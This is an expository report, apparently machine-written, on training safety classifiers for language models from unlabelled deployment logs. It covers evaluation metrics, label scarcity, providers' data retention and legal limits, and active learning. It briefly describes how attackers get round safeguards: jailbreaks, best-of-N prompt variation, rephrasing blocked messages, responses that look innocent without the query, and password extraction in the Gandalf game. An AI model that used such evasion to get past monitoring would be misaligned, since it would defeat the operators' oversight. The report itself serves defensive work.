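# Using unlabelled deployment queries and generations to improve safety classifiers for language models

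## Safety classifiers and the shortage of labelled examples

A safety classifier is a model that scores a user's query to a language model, the model's response, or both for harmfulness, so that the operator can block the text, escalate it or have a person review it. Some safety classifiers are small language models with a scoring layer on top. Others are large models that are given a written policy to apply, or probes, which are small classifiers that take the language model's internal activations as input. Most safety classifiers are trained on examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. A company that runs a popular chatbot has a huge deployment log of queries and responses from real use, but almost none of them are labelled.

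Developers also train the language model itself to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training changes what the model writes, whereas a classifier judges the text separately and can catch harmful text that the training failed to prevent. OpenAI uses both as layers of one defence, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). It adds the classifier because refusal training fails fairly often. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts built to get round safeguards) despite extensive safety training. An operator can also replace a classifier without retraining the language model, which helps when a new kind of attack appears between releases.

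### Query, response or exchange

A classifier that reads only the query can stop a request before the model runs, but it has to predict whether the response would be harmful. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how often a prompt's label matches the label of the response. They gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and had another language model judge the responses. The labels matched in only 50.46% of 41,944 pairs, mostly because the models handled malicious prompts safely. Part of the mismatch arises because two of the four prompt sources label prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) rather than harm as such. This explains less well why results varied between models, with 509 prompts drawing a harmful response from at least one of the seven and only 18 from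 all seven.

The same team fine-tuned five classifiers and then tested them without the response. For four of the five, more than half of the exchanges they would have blocked were safe. When the classifiers were given the response, that share fell to roughly four in ten. The comparison is a little unfair to query classifiers, because these five were trained on prompts and responses together.

A classifier that reads only the response can also miss attacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could get a model to write answers that look innocent until one reads the query. The Anthropic team therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the query and response together. People recruited to attack the system found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an older design with separate input and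 output classifiers. The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run. Two vulnerabilities are too few to give a reliable ratio between the two rates, but it makes sense that the rate was lower when the classifier could see the whole exchange.

Sometimes even the exchange gives a classifier too little context. A request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something different after earlier signs of distress, possibly in another conversation, as OpenAI described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026).

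### The basic measures

A classifier gives each item a score and flags everything that scores above a threshold the operator picks. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 exchanges, 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of traffic that is harmful, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, 80 of 179, or about 45%. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, 179 of 10,000, or about 1.8%.

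A classifier can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision, and the two measures are easy to confuse. In the table, the false positive rate is 1%, but more than half of the flags are wrong. The share of wrong flags rises as the harm gets rarer. Plain accuracy is close to useless here, because a classifier that flagged nothing would be right 99% of the time.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but loses some recall. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI compared the problem to screening for a rare disease and said it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

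Researchers often summarise a classifier's performance in one number. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a single threshold, and is 0.57 in the table. AUROC covers all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so 0.3 is poor on a balanced test set but impressive where one item in a thousand is harmful.

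Each of these numbers holds only for data similar to the data that produced it. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) encountered it while building OpenAI's moderation system, as described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. Public datasets of abusive text tend to contain short passages from sources like Twitter and Wikipedia. The texts in OpenAI's own traffic were much longer, and prompts often contained worked examples. Models trained on the public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's traffic.

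### Why labels are scarce

Harmful items are rare. Among sampled user prompts, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. At those rates, collecting 1,000 examples of threatening hate by labelling random prompts would take about 5.9 million labels (1,000 / 0.00017), and collecting 1,000 examples of self-harm would take 2.5 million. Pooling all the categories gives limited help, because sexual content, at 1.49%, made up much of the 3.4% of randomly sampled items that carried any undesired label.

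More recent figures are in the same range. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These messages mostly show distress rather than misuse, but a classifier still has to find them among a much larger number of other messages. OpenAI warned that at such low rates, a small change in the method of measurement can change the estimate a lot. Harmful responses can be rarer than harmful queries because models refuse. About half of the prompts that Mishra and colleagues used were labelled malicious, but 3.66% of the responses were harmful.

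Human labelling is also slow. In *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), six students labelled difficult prompts, taking a median of 57 seconds per label. At that pace 5.9 million labels would take about 93,000 hours, or some 47 years of full-time work. That estimate is too high, because the students also wrote a sentence on what the user wanted, and plainly harmless prompts are quicker to label. But even at five seconds each, the labels would take about 8,000 hours for one subcategory of harm. Raters also struggle to stay focused and consistent when nearly everything they see is harmless, according to *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a filter built at Google for offensive pairings of search query and advertisement.

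Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on models of many sizes with between 32 and a million labels. They defined a probe's error as 1 − AUROC. With more labels, the error falls from 0.5, which is chance, towards a floor that depends on the size of the monitored model. Getting halfway to the floor took 8,200 labels on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 240 on one with 72 billion. At that point, the probe on the larger model had an AUROC of only about 0.72. The task was to tell true factual statements from false ones, with equal numbers of each, so 240 labels means 120 positive examples. At a prevalence of 0.017%, finding 120 positives by random labelling would require labelling about 700,000 prompts. Wu and Wei also point out that each new model and each new area of harm needs a retrained probe, and therefore new labels.

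The labels may also be wrong. Researchers usually report agreement between annotators as kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement expected by chance; 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Mishra and colleagues had two people label the same 1,050 pairs. The two agreed on 92.57% of the pairs, with a κ of 0.664. One marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other 103. These totals imply that they agreed on only 93 of the 171 pairs that either of them marked as harmful, and that about 90% of their agreements were on pairs both considered harmless.

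Annotators agree less on borderline material. Ferrao and colleagues picked prompts on which an ensemble of classifiers was unsure, and got a κ of 0.55 between annotators. Their labels also contradicted the original dataset's on 27.5% of prompts. Selecting annotators carefully helps. The eight who passed a screening test for *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful steps in models' reasoning, reached agreement of 0.74 in one group and 0.80 in the other. Experts disagree too. OpenAI reports that clinicians who judged ChatGPT's responses to people in distress agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. Such noise in the labels limits how well a classifier can perform. When Kumar and colleagues tried deeper networks on their noisy, imbalanced labels, the networks often only became more confident in wrong answers.

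Some labels need specialists. A layperson can recognise a threat, but it takes a biologist to judge whether an answer about a pathogen would give real help to someone building a weapon, and few biologists want to spend all day labelling. OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians for its work on mental health. Even labelling general harm requires a standing workforce. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relied on a core of 20 to 30 long-term annotators for its dataset. The work can also harm annotators. Markov and colleagues described how OpenAI's vendors had counsellors vet annotators beforehand, offered them mental health support and let them opt out at any point.

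Finally, labels go out of date. OpenAI noted that a conventional classifier is not given the policy behind its training labels and has to infer it from the examples. When the policy changes, some of the old labels become wrong and the classifier has to be retrained. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models avoid this by taking the policy as input with each request. However, they are slower and more expensive to run, and OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform them.

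Labelling by machine is cheap. Labelling 56,931 sentences with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for *HarmThoughts* cost $22.38, and at that rate 5.9 million items would cost about $2,300. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 50,000 online comments and in a working review queue at Google. They reported that the models matched the human verdict on 90% of the comments and improved the use of rater capacity in the queue by 41.5%. These gains are useful, but a 10% error rate is very high when the prevalence is 0.04%, so there is still a shortage of labels that someone has good reason to trust on the rare items that matter.

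### The case for deployment data, and the case against

Deployment data is already plentiful, and it comes from the traffic the classifier will have to judge. An experiment by Markov and colleagues, which tested several classifiers on real OpenAI traffic, shows how much this match helps. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples reached an AUPRC of 0.063 on self-harm. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples (text that a model or a template produced for training) raised the score to 0.086, and then adding 60,000 labelled production examples raised it to 0.621. Adding 100,000 unlabelled production items to the public set alone raised the score from 0.063 to 0.281.

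Logs also contain current attacks. People keep inventing new ways to get past safeguards, and a curated dataset doesn't include any that appeared after its release.

However, most of a log is harmless, and nobody knows which parts are not. Unlabelled text also helps less once good labels are plentiful. When the labelled production data was included, the same 100,000 unlabelled items raised the self-harm score only from 0.621 to 0.632, and the score for hateful content got slightly worse. If an existing filter removes the worst material before it reaches the log, a classifier trained on the rest has no examples of it. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues sampled rejected advertisements as well as those that users saw.

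Curated or synthetic data may work better than deployment data for some harms. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on synthetic data, and the final system flagged only 0.05% of live traffic while resisting attacks well. Logs probably could not have supplied the harmful half of that training set, since presumably few users ask for such things. The team still used real conversations for calibration and testing. They set thresholds for earlier versions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the 0.05% by shadow deployment, which means running a classifier on live traffic and recording its outputs without acting on them. Deployment data therefore seems most valuable for training when the harm is uncommon but does appear in logs, as with self-harm. For the rarest harms, its main use is probably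 to show how the classifier handles ordinary users' conversations.

There are several ways to put unlabelled data to work:

- Let the current classifier help choose which items people label next, which is active learning. About 40% of the items that Markov and colleagues chose this way carried an undesired label.
- Train on a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one together, which is semi-supervised learning. Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, reached an F1 of 0.856 on harmful prompts with 2,000 labels, against 0.870 with all 77,000.
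- Look for a separation between harmful and harmless items in the monitored model's activations.
- Retrain the classifier on labels it assigned itself (self-training), with some protection against its own mistakes.
- Have a different and usually stronger model label the log.
- Generate synthetic examples of harms that the log barely contains, and use real traffic to keep them realistic.
- Set the threshold on live traffic, where anyone can count flags without a single label.

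## What deployment logs contain and when they may be used

Every method on that list depends on what the provider has stored and is allowed to reuse. For many conversations, this is much less than what passed through the model.

### What a provider can record

A deployment log mainly consists of the query, the response and the earlier turns of the conversation. If the model can use tools, the log can also include its tool calls, such as a web search or a command it ran. The provider can add scores from its safety classifiers, ratings and reports from users, and any later action against the account. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use by default, and these may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs.

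Activations are usually too large to store in full. A hypothetical model with 80 layers and 8,192 two-byte numbers per layer would produce about 1.3 megabytes of activations for each token (a word or piece of a word). The activations for a 1,000-token exchange would take about 1.3 gigabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for the text. A provider that wants to train a probe can store activations from a single layer, or keep the text and run it through the model again later. Rerunning works only while the provider still has the text and that version of the model. OpenAI caches some intermediate results (key/value tensors) to avoid processing the same prompt twice, but they expire within 24 hours.

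Several of these records are weak evidence about whether an exchange was harmful.

| Record | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| High classifier score | The exchange is harmful | It repeats the mistakes of the classifier that needs improving |
| Refusal by the model | The query was harmful | Models also refuse harmless requests |
| Thumbs-down from the user | The response was bad | Users also dislike correct refusals and dull answers |
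| Many near-identical queries | Someone is trying to get past a safeguard | Frustrated users rephrase too |
| Tool call that scans a network | The model helped with an attack | An authorised security test looks the same |
| Account ban | The user misused the model | Most of the account's conversations may be harmless |
| Successful appeal | An earlier flag was wrong | Few people appeal, and those who do are not typical |

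### Blocked queries and changing users

If a classifier blocks a query before the model runs, there is no response to log, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the model would have refused or given a harmless answer. The query is a poor guide to this, because Mishra and colleagues found a mismatch between prompt and response labels. The classifier's past decisions therefore limit the data available for training its successor. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Banks have it with loans, because they see repayment only from the applicants they approved.

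If the provider retrains on its log and counts every blocked query as harmful, the new classifier also learns to block harmless queries that the old one blocked by mistake. The log contains no responses to those queries that could reveal the mistake. It does contain the full text of harmful exchanges that the old classifier missed, but someone has to find them.

A provider can fill in part of the missing data by running some blocked queries through the model and withholding the responses from the user. This produces on-policy data, meaning responses from the monitored model in its normal use, but it can't show what the user would have written next. It also uses compute and leaves the provider with more harmful text.

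People who learn of a filter also change what they send. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes bad actors who probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. Others presumably move to another provider or to a model they run themselves, so their queries no longer appear in the log. If the flag rate falls after a new filter goes live, misuse may have fallen, or the filter may be detecting less of it.

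### Consumer terms

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) let the company train models on conversations unless the user opts out. Even after an opt-out, Anthropic still trains on conversations that users send as feedback and on those flagged for safety review. It says it uses the flagged conversations to detect harmful content, enforce its policies and advance safety research. The privacy policy that took effect on July 8, 2026 kept both exceptions, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* describes the use of flagged conversations slightly more narrowly, as including training models for its Safeguards team, but both wordings cover training a safety classifier.

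The exception for flagged conversations is older than the opt-out. Until 2025, Anthropic trained on ordinary consumer chats only if users opted in (Wheeler, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, 2025), but it could already train on flagged chats. Anthropic said in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that the additional data would make its harm detection more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. That is plausible, because flagged conversations alone contain none of the harm that the classifier missed and very little ordinary use.

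The exception also skews the training pool. Suppose that half of the earlier hypothetical 10,000 exchanges come from users who opted out and who otherwise behave like everyone else. The provider can train on all 5,000 from the other half, but only on the 90 or so opted-out exchanges that the classifier flagged, of which 40 are harmful. Harmful items then make up 1.8% of the pool, although the true prevalence is 1%. The classifier missed 20 harmful exchanges in total, and the provider cannot train on the 10 from users who opted out, even though missed harmful exchanges are the most useful examples for training a new classifier.

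OpenAI's terms are less explicit about classifiers. OpenAI trains on individual users' content unless they opt out, but if a user who has opted out gives feedback, the entire conversation may be used, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists preventing misuse, including by monitoring content, as one of its uses of personal data. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also allow it to use content to keep its services safe, and let users opt out of having their content used to train its models. That opt-out covers safety classifiers if they count as models under the terms, but may not if they count as a means of keeping the services safe. Authorised staff may read conversations to investigate abuse even if the user has opted out, because OpenAI applies the opt-out only to reading conversations to improve models.

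In 2025, Google's terms depended on the product. In the consumer Gemini app, human reviewers could read a sample of chats, and Google kept the reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deleted their activity. Developers who used the Gemini API for free gave Google permission to use their text to improve its products. Google logged paying developers' text for a limited time to detect policy violations and did not use it to improve its products.

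Retention periods also limit which logs can be used. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps chats that users allow it to train on for up to five years in de-identified form, and feedback for five years. It keeps the text of flagged chats for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven, so the scores can outlast the text by up to five years. Scores alone are enough to study trends but not to train a text classifier. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps content it has banned. It keeps temporary chats, which it doesn't train on, for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

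### Business customers and zero retention

Neither company trains on business customers' text by default. OpenAI's business terms let it use this text to provide the service, comply with the law and enforce its policies, but not to develop or improve its services. Running a classifier on a customer's traffic is enforcement, but retraining the classifier on that traffic looks more like improving the service, so on a plain reading the terms rule it out. Both companies delete ordinary API text within about 30 days, though Anthropic applies the same two-year and seven-year periods to flagged business chats as to consumer ones, according to *How long do you store my organization's data?*

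Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider stores no prompts or responses once it has processed a request. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering these agreements for its most capable models and began requiring 30 days of retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one works.

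Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that customers objected to the requirement and that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. Anthropic still retains data for thirty days by default, but its *Covered Models* (2026) temporarily allows eligible customers to use its Fable models without retention for their own internal applications. The exception applies while Anthropic introduces a system that can keep monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls.

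OpenAI is taking a similar approach with Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, so it can count flags but can't check whether they were right or train on the underlying text. Customers may share the text when they appeal, but a sample of appeals mostly comes from people who think they were wrongly flagged.

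Some of this missing traffic may be harmful. According to Willing, Anthropic told customers that some of the misuse it had seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise accounts. An attacker who uses a company's account is covered by that company's privacy terms. OpenAI also retains nothing from its moderation endpoint, a safety classifier offered as a service, so the text developers send to it leaves no log.

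### Legal limits

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. OpenAI relies on legitimate interests as its basis for using personal data to improve its models (*Europe privacy policy*, 2026). A company that uses this basis has to weigh its interests against the rights of users, and users can object. The GDPR also restricts reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, and keeping it longer than necessary.

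Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter conditions for data on health, sex life, ethnic origin, religion and political opinions. Safety classifiers need a lot of such data. A conversation that shows suicidal intent very probably counts as health data, and examples of hateful text often mention someone's religion or ethnicity. Deleting data is also difficult once training has begun. If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic won't use it in future training, but the chat stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained.

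US law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and, since 2024, to preserve what they reported for a year. Possessing such images is otherwise a federal crime, so a company can't simply use what it reports as training data. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for this material and keeps suspected images for manual review, even when the customer has zero data retention.

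The US definition of child sexual abuse material covers images and video, but Canada's Criminal Code also includes some written material. In Britain, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information useful to a terrorist. A safety team probably has such an excuse, but it would want legal advice before sending bomb-making instructions to a labelling contractor.

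### Masking and aggregate analysis

Providers reduce the privacy risk by removing personal details from text before they use it. Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID and filters or obfuscates sensitive data. Masking typically replaces a name, address or phone number with a placeholder. This does little damage to a malware classifier, but it can ruin examples of stalking or harassment, where the harm lies in the personal details. A request for a senator's office address and a request for an ex-partner's home address may look identical after masking. Masking only the training data also creates a distribution shift, because live queries contain real names. Masking live queries too avoids the shift, but the classifier then never receives the personal details.

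Developers normally use user IDs to put all of one person's conversations in either the training set or the test set. If the IDs are removed, near-copies of the same attack can end up in both, and the classifier's test score will be too high. The provider also can't link requests that are suspicious only in combination. Replacing each ID with a random code preserves the link, but the data still counts as personal under the GDPR. Under an older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, the company separated flagged text from user IDs to train its classifiers but could re-identify the user to enforce its rules.

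Aggregate analysis lets staff study a log without reading individual conversations. Anthropic does this with a system called Clio (Tamkin et al., *Clio*, 2024). A language model first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio then converts the summaries into numerical vectors and groups similar ones. A model writes a title and description for each group, Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, and a model finally checks for any remaining private information.

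Anthropic compared Clio's groups with the output of its safety classifiers and found topics where the classifiers were wrong. For example, the classifiers flagged some people who wanted advice on their own CVs and some discussions of combat in Dungeons & Dragons. Developers can use such findings to decide where to collect more labels. However, training a classifier on these cases requires the underlying text, and someone still has to get permission to use it. The minimum group size can also hide rare harms. If three users in a million ask about nerve agents, a privacy threshold is likely to remove that group, even though a safety team would want to see it.

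### Public logs as a substitute

Outside researchers rarely have access to deployment logs and mostly work with three public datasets. WildChat (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations from people who consented to the release of their chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from a public demo and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers. ToxicChat (Lin and colleagues, 2023) has only about 10,000 user prompts, taken from the same demo, but people checked and labelled them for toxicity.

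The users of these sites differ from a provider's customers. The sites were free and required no account, and many users wanted to test the models or get around restrictions elsewhere. Automated filters marked about 10% of user turns in WildChat as toxic, and ToxicChat's labels mark about 7% of its prompts as toxic. Both shares are well above the 3.4% that Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's traffic. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but a classifier tuned to the public prevalence would probably overestimate the harm in a provider's traffic.

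Consent also affects what the public logs contain. People who know their chats will become public are less likely to paste in a medical record or a confidential contract, but a classifier has to handle such texts without raising false alarms. The logs also contain few or no tool calls, company documents or long coding sessions. The responses come from models of 2023 and early 2024, so they are off-policy (produced by a model other than the monitored one) when used to build a classifier for a current system. This matters less for a query classifier than for an exchange classifier, although many of the jailbreaks in these datasets target weaknesses that newer models no longer have.

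## Choosing which conversations people label

Even a provider that is allowed to use its logs can afford to have people label only a tiny part of them. Markov and colleagues described how OpenAI used active learning in 2022 to choose what people would label. The classifier was a small GPT model. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but companies still use parts of the method.

### OpenAI's 2022 pipeline

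Each round had five steps:

1. OpenAI drew a large random sample of production text and masked the personal data in it.
2. The latest classifier scored every item for eight categories of harm.
3. Three selection routes ran in parallel. One picked items at random. One picked at random among items that scored above a threshold in some category. One picked the items whose score in a category was closest to 0.5.
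4. OpenAI pooled the selected items and resampled them to stop large groups from dominating.
5. People labelled the result, and OpenAI added it to the training set and retrained the classifier.

Sampling high-scoring conversations presumably supplies most of the harmful examples. It also finds false positives. Because the sampling isn't limited to the very highest scores, labellers also see less blatant cases.

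Uncertainty sampling means choosing conversations that the classifier scores near 0.5 for people to label. These labels are more informative than labels on conversations scored 0.99, which usually confirm what the classifier has already learned, because a score near 0.5 means the classifier rates both answers as about equally likely.

Random sampling finds little harm, but it is the only route that selects conversations resembling ordinary traffic. Without it, the training set would consist almost entirely of harmful and borderline text, and OpenAI couldn't use the labels to estimate how common harmful text is or how much of it the classifier misses.

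The resampling step grouped items by metadata, though Markov and colleagues don't say which metadata. Each group's weight was proportional to the square root of its size. Suppose one application contributes 10,000 selected items and another contributes 100. Sampling in proportion to size would give the smaller application about 1% of the labels, while weighting by the square roots, 100 and 10, gives it about 9%. OpenAI also changed the mix of routes over time as traffic and priority categories changed.

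### Active learning against random selection

To test the pipeline, the team started two training sets from the same 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they trained a classifier, scored 500,000 production samples and had people label about 2,000 of them. The pipeline selected these samples for one training set, and the team chose them at random for the other. People labelled about 40% of the pipeline's selections as undesired, compared with 3.4% of the random ones.

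| Category | Rate, random | Rate, active learning | Labels needed for 1,000 examples, random | Labels needed, active learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 67,000 | 3,900 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 208,000 | 10,100 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 588,000 | 32,400 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 1.1 million | 54,000 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 3.3 million | 149,000 |

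The last two columns are 1,000 divided by the rate. For threatening hate, random selection needs about 3.3 million labels (1,000 / 0.0003) and active learning about 149,000 (1,000 / 0.0067). At the 57 seconds per label that Ferrao and colleagues measured, random selection would take about 27 years of full-time work and active learning a little over one year.

The figure for threatening hate is uncertain, however. Each training set gained about 6,000 labels, so the 0.03% rate in the random set represents about two items. That count is consistent with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.12%, so the 22-fold gain could be anywhere from about sixfold to more than a hundredfold. The gain for sexual content is much better supported, because it is based on about 90 sexual items in the random set and roughly 1,500 in the selected set.

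Active learning also left most threats unlabelled. If 0.03% of samples are threats, each pool of 500,000 would contain about 150, and the pipeline picked about 13 of them per round. One reason is that eight categories shared 2,000 labels. A provider that mainly cared about threats could use the whole batch to label likely threats.

The classifiers trained on the selected items also improved more in every category than those trained on random ones. Markov and colleagues report a gain of up to tenfold for rare categories, but they measured it on about 5,500 production samples. If they drew those at random, the set contained only a handful of self-harm items and perhaps two threats. They also tested the selection methods only in combination, so the experiment doesn't show how much uncertainty sampling added beyond labelling the high-scoring items.

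### When selection doesn't help

More recent evidence suggests that choosing uncertain items adds little once harmful items are common in the pool. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They started with 30 labelled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds. Two of their four selection methods chose uncertain comments and two chose varied ones.

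None of the four methods reliably beat random selection. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, did best in 11 of 12 comparisons, but by very little. With human labels, its F1 averaged 0.658 over the ten rounds, against 0.647 for random selection.

This is consistent with the OpenAI result. Hakimi and colleagues had already used a language model to cut 277,902 comments down to the 25,974 about immigration, and about 22% of those were hostile. At that rate, labelling 500 random comments yields about 110 hostile ones, whereas at a prevalence of 0.04% it would most likely yield none. Hakimi and colleagues warn that their finding may not carry over to unfiltered pools. Most of the benefit in OpenAI's case probably came from finding harmful text at all, and random labelling after a filter that takes little compute would probably have captured a good part of it.

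A filter can also discard harmful items. Hakimi and colleagues used a second language model to check 500 of the comments their filter had removed, and it found no hostile ones. That result is still compatible with a hostile rate of up to about 0.6%, or some 1,500 of the roughly 252,000 comments removed. The second model may also have missed some.

### Harmful items with low scores

The same problem affects the classifier in an active learning pipeline. If it gives a harmful conversation a score of 0.01, neither the high-score route nor the near-0.5 route will select that conversation for labelling. The classifier then trains mostly on harm that resembles what it already catches, so repeated retraining doesn't correct the mistake.

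Only random sampling can find harmful conversations that the classifier scores near zero, and it is slow. Suppose that 200 of 500,000 conversations involve self-harm and the classifier scores 50 of those below 0.01. If the provider labels 500 random conversations per round, it will find one of the 50 about every 20 rounds. So the provider needs random labels, but they aren't enough for rare harms.

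*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) shows how large this blind spot can be. Researchers examined 1,000 posts that the social network's moderation service had labelled and 1,000 random posts. They agreed with 83.7% of the service's labels, so its precision was good. In the random posts, however, they found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as the service had, which gives a recall of about 22%. Reviewing only the labelled posts would not have revealed this low recall. Bluesky's service combines automation with human moderators and covers public posts, so its recall isn't a guide to that of a chatbot's classifier.

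The source of the training labels also affects what share of a classifier's errors are confident. When Hakimi and colleagues trained classifiers on human labels, 2–14% of the errors had a confidence above 0.9. The share was 11–30% with labels from GPT-5.2 and 21–39% with labels from the open-weight model Qwen3.5. Uncertainty sampling will therefore probably catch fewer of a classifier's errors if the provider trained it on machine labels.

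### Finding what the classifier misses

One remedy is to score the same traffic with a second model and have people label only the items that it flags as harmful and the classifier doesn't. This still misses harm that neither model flags. At the price paid for *HarmThoughts*, a language model could screen a random sample of 500,000 short items for about $200, though whole conversations would cost more.

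Anthropic's comparison of its classifiers with *Clio* (2024) worked in a similar way. A Claude model gave each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5, and the team found a correlation of 0.71 between each cluster's average score and the share that the classifiers flagged. Besides the false alarms on CVs and Dungeons & Dragons, the team found harm that the classifiers often missed, such as translations of sexually explicit text. In a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers flagged 31% of conversations. A provider can send labellers a sample from such a cluster, whatever the individual scores.

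Anthropic drops Clio's minimum cluster size for safety investigations, so small clusters can appear, but Clio finds patterns across many conversations and isn't suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that cluster descriptions sometimes overstate safety issues, especially if the model has to name a problem in every conversation. Anthropic recommends letting the model answer that there is nothing notable. A safety team should also read some of the conversations in a cluster with an alarming title before spending its labelling budget on it.

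Taking a few items from each cluster can also make a batch of labelled items more varied. Markov and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI didn't try this in 2022 because it lacked the computing power. Hakimi and colleagues tested two methods of selecting for variety, and neither did better than chance. Google has used clusters differently, according to joejoe1313's blog summary, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025). A language model first labels a large pool of text. Clustering then finds items that lie close together but have opposite labels, and experts label those. In Google's work on advertising safety, a few hundred expert labels replaced about 100,000 from crowdworkers, and the larger of the models agreed better with experts. Some of that gain must come from using experts rather than from the selection method. Because Google's method selects confusing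 cases, it may miss harmful items in the middle of a harmless cluster.

Developers can also choose messages based on the sender's behaviour, which doesn't depend on the message's own score. *Open Sourcing Roblox PII Classifier* (Roblox, 2025) describes how the gaming platform trains a classifier to detect people who share or ask for personal information in chat. Roblox tried several ways of sampling its 6.1 billion daily messages. The two most effective were uncertainty sampling and taking unflagged messages from users whose other recent messages the filter had flagged. Someone whose message gets blocked often rephrases it until it goes through, so these unflagged messages contain wording that the classifier doesn't yet recognise.

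Roblox reports 98% recall at a 1% false positive rate on its own English test set, but doesn't say how much each sampler contributed. The same idea should work for a chatbot. A provider could label the conversations that follow a block or a refusal, if it can link them to the same user. This method would miss people who get through on their first attempt.

User reports are probably less useful for chatbots than for social networks. On a social network, the target of a threat can report it, but someone who gets instructions for a weapon from a chatbot has no reason to report the conversation. Reports are better suited to harm that the model does to its user, such as a cruel response to someone in distress.

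Once a provider has one example of a new attack, it can search its log for similar text, usually by converting each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finding the nearest neighbours. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of prompts from a game in which players trick a model into revealing a password, used this method for attack types too rare to find by random sampling. Once the researchers had a few examples, they trained a simple classifier on the embeddings and repeatedly labelled the prompt closest to its decision boundary. They needed only 100 to 200 labels per category. To save storage and computation, they used 1,000 prompts from each of 18 game settings rather than all 270,000. For a harm that appears once in 100,000 conversations, a provider would have to search far more of its log. The search may also miss an attack in another language or in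 code if its embedding is too far from the original example's.

### Current practice at OpenAI

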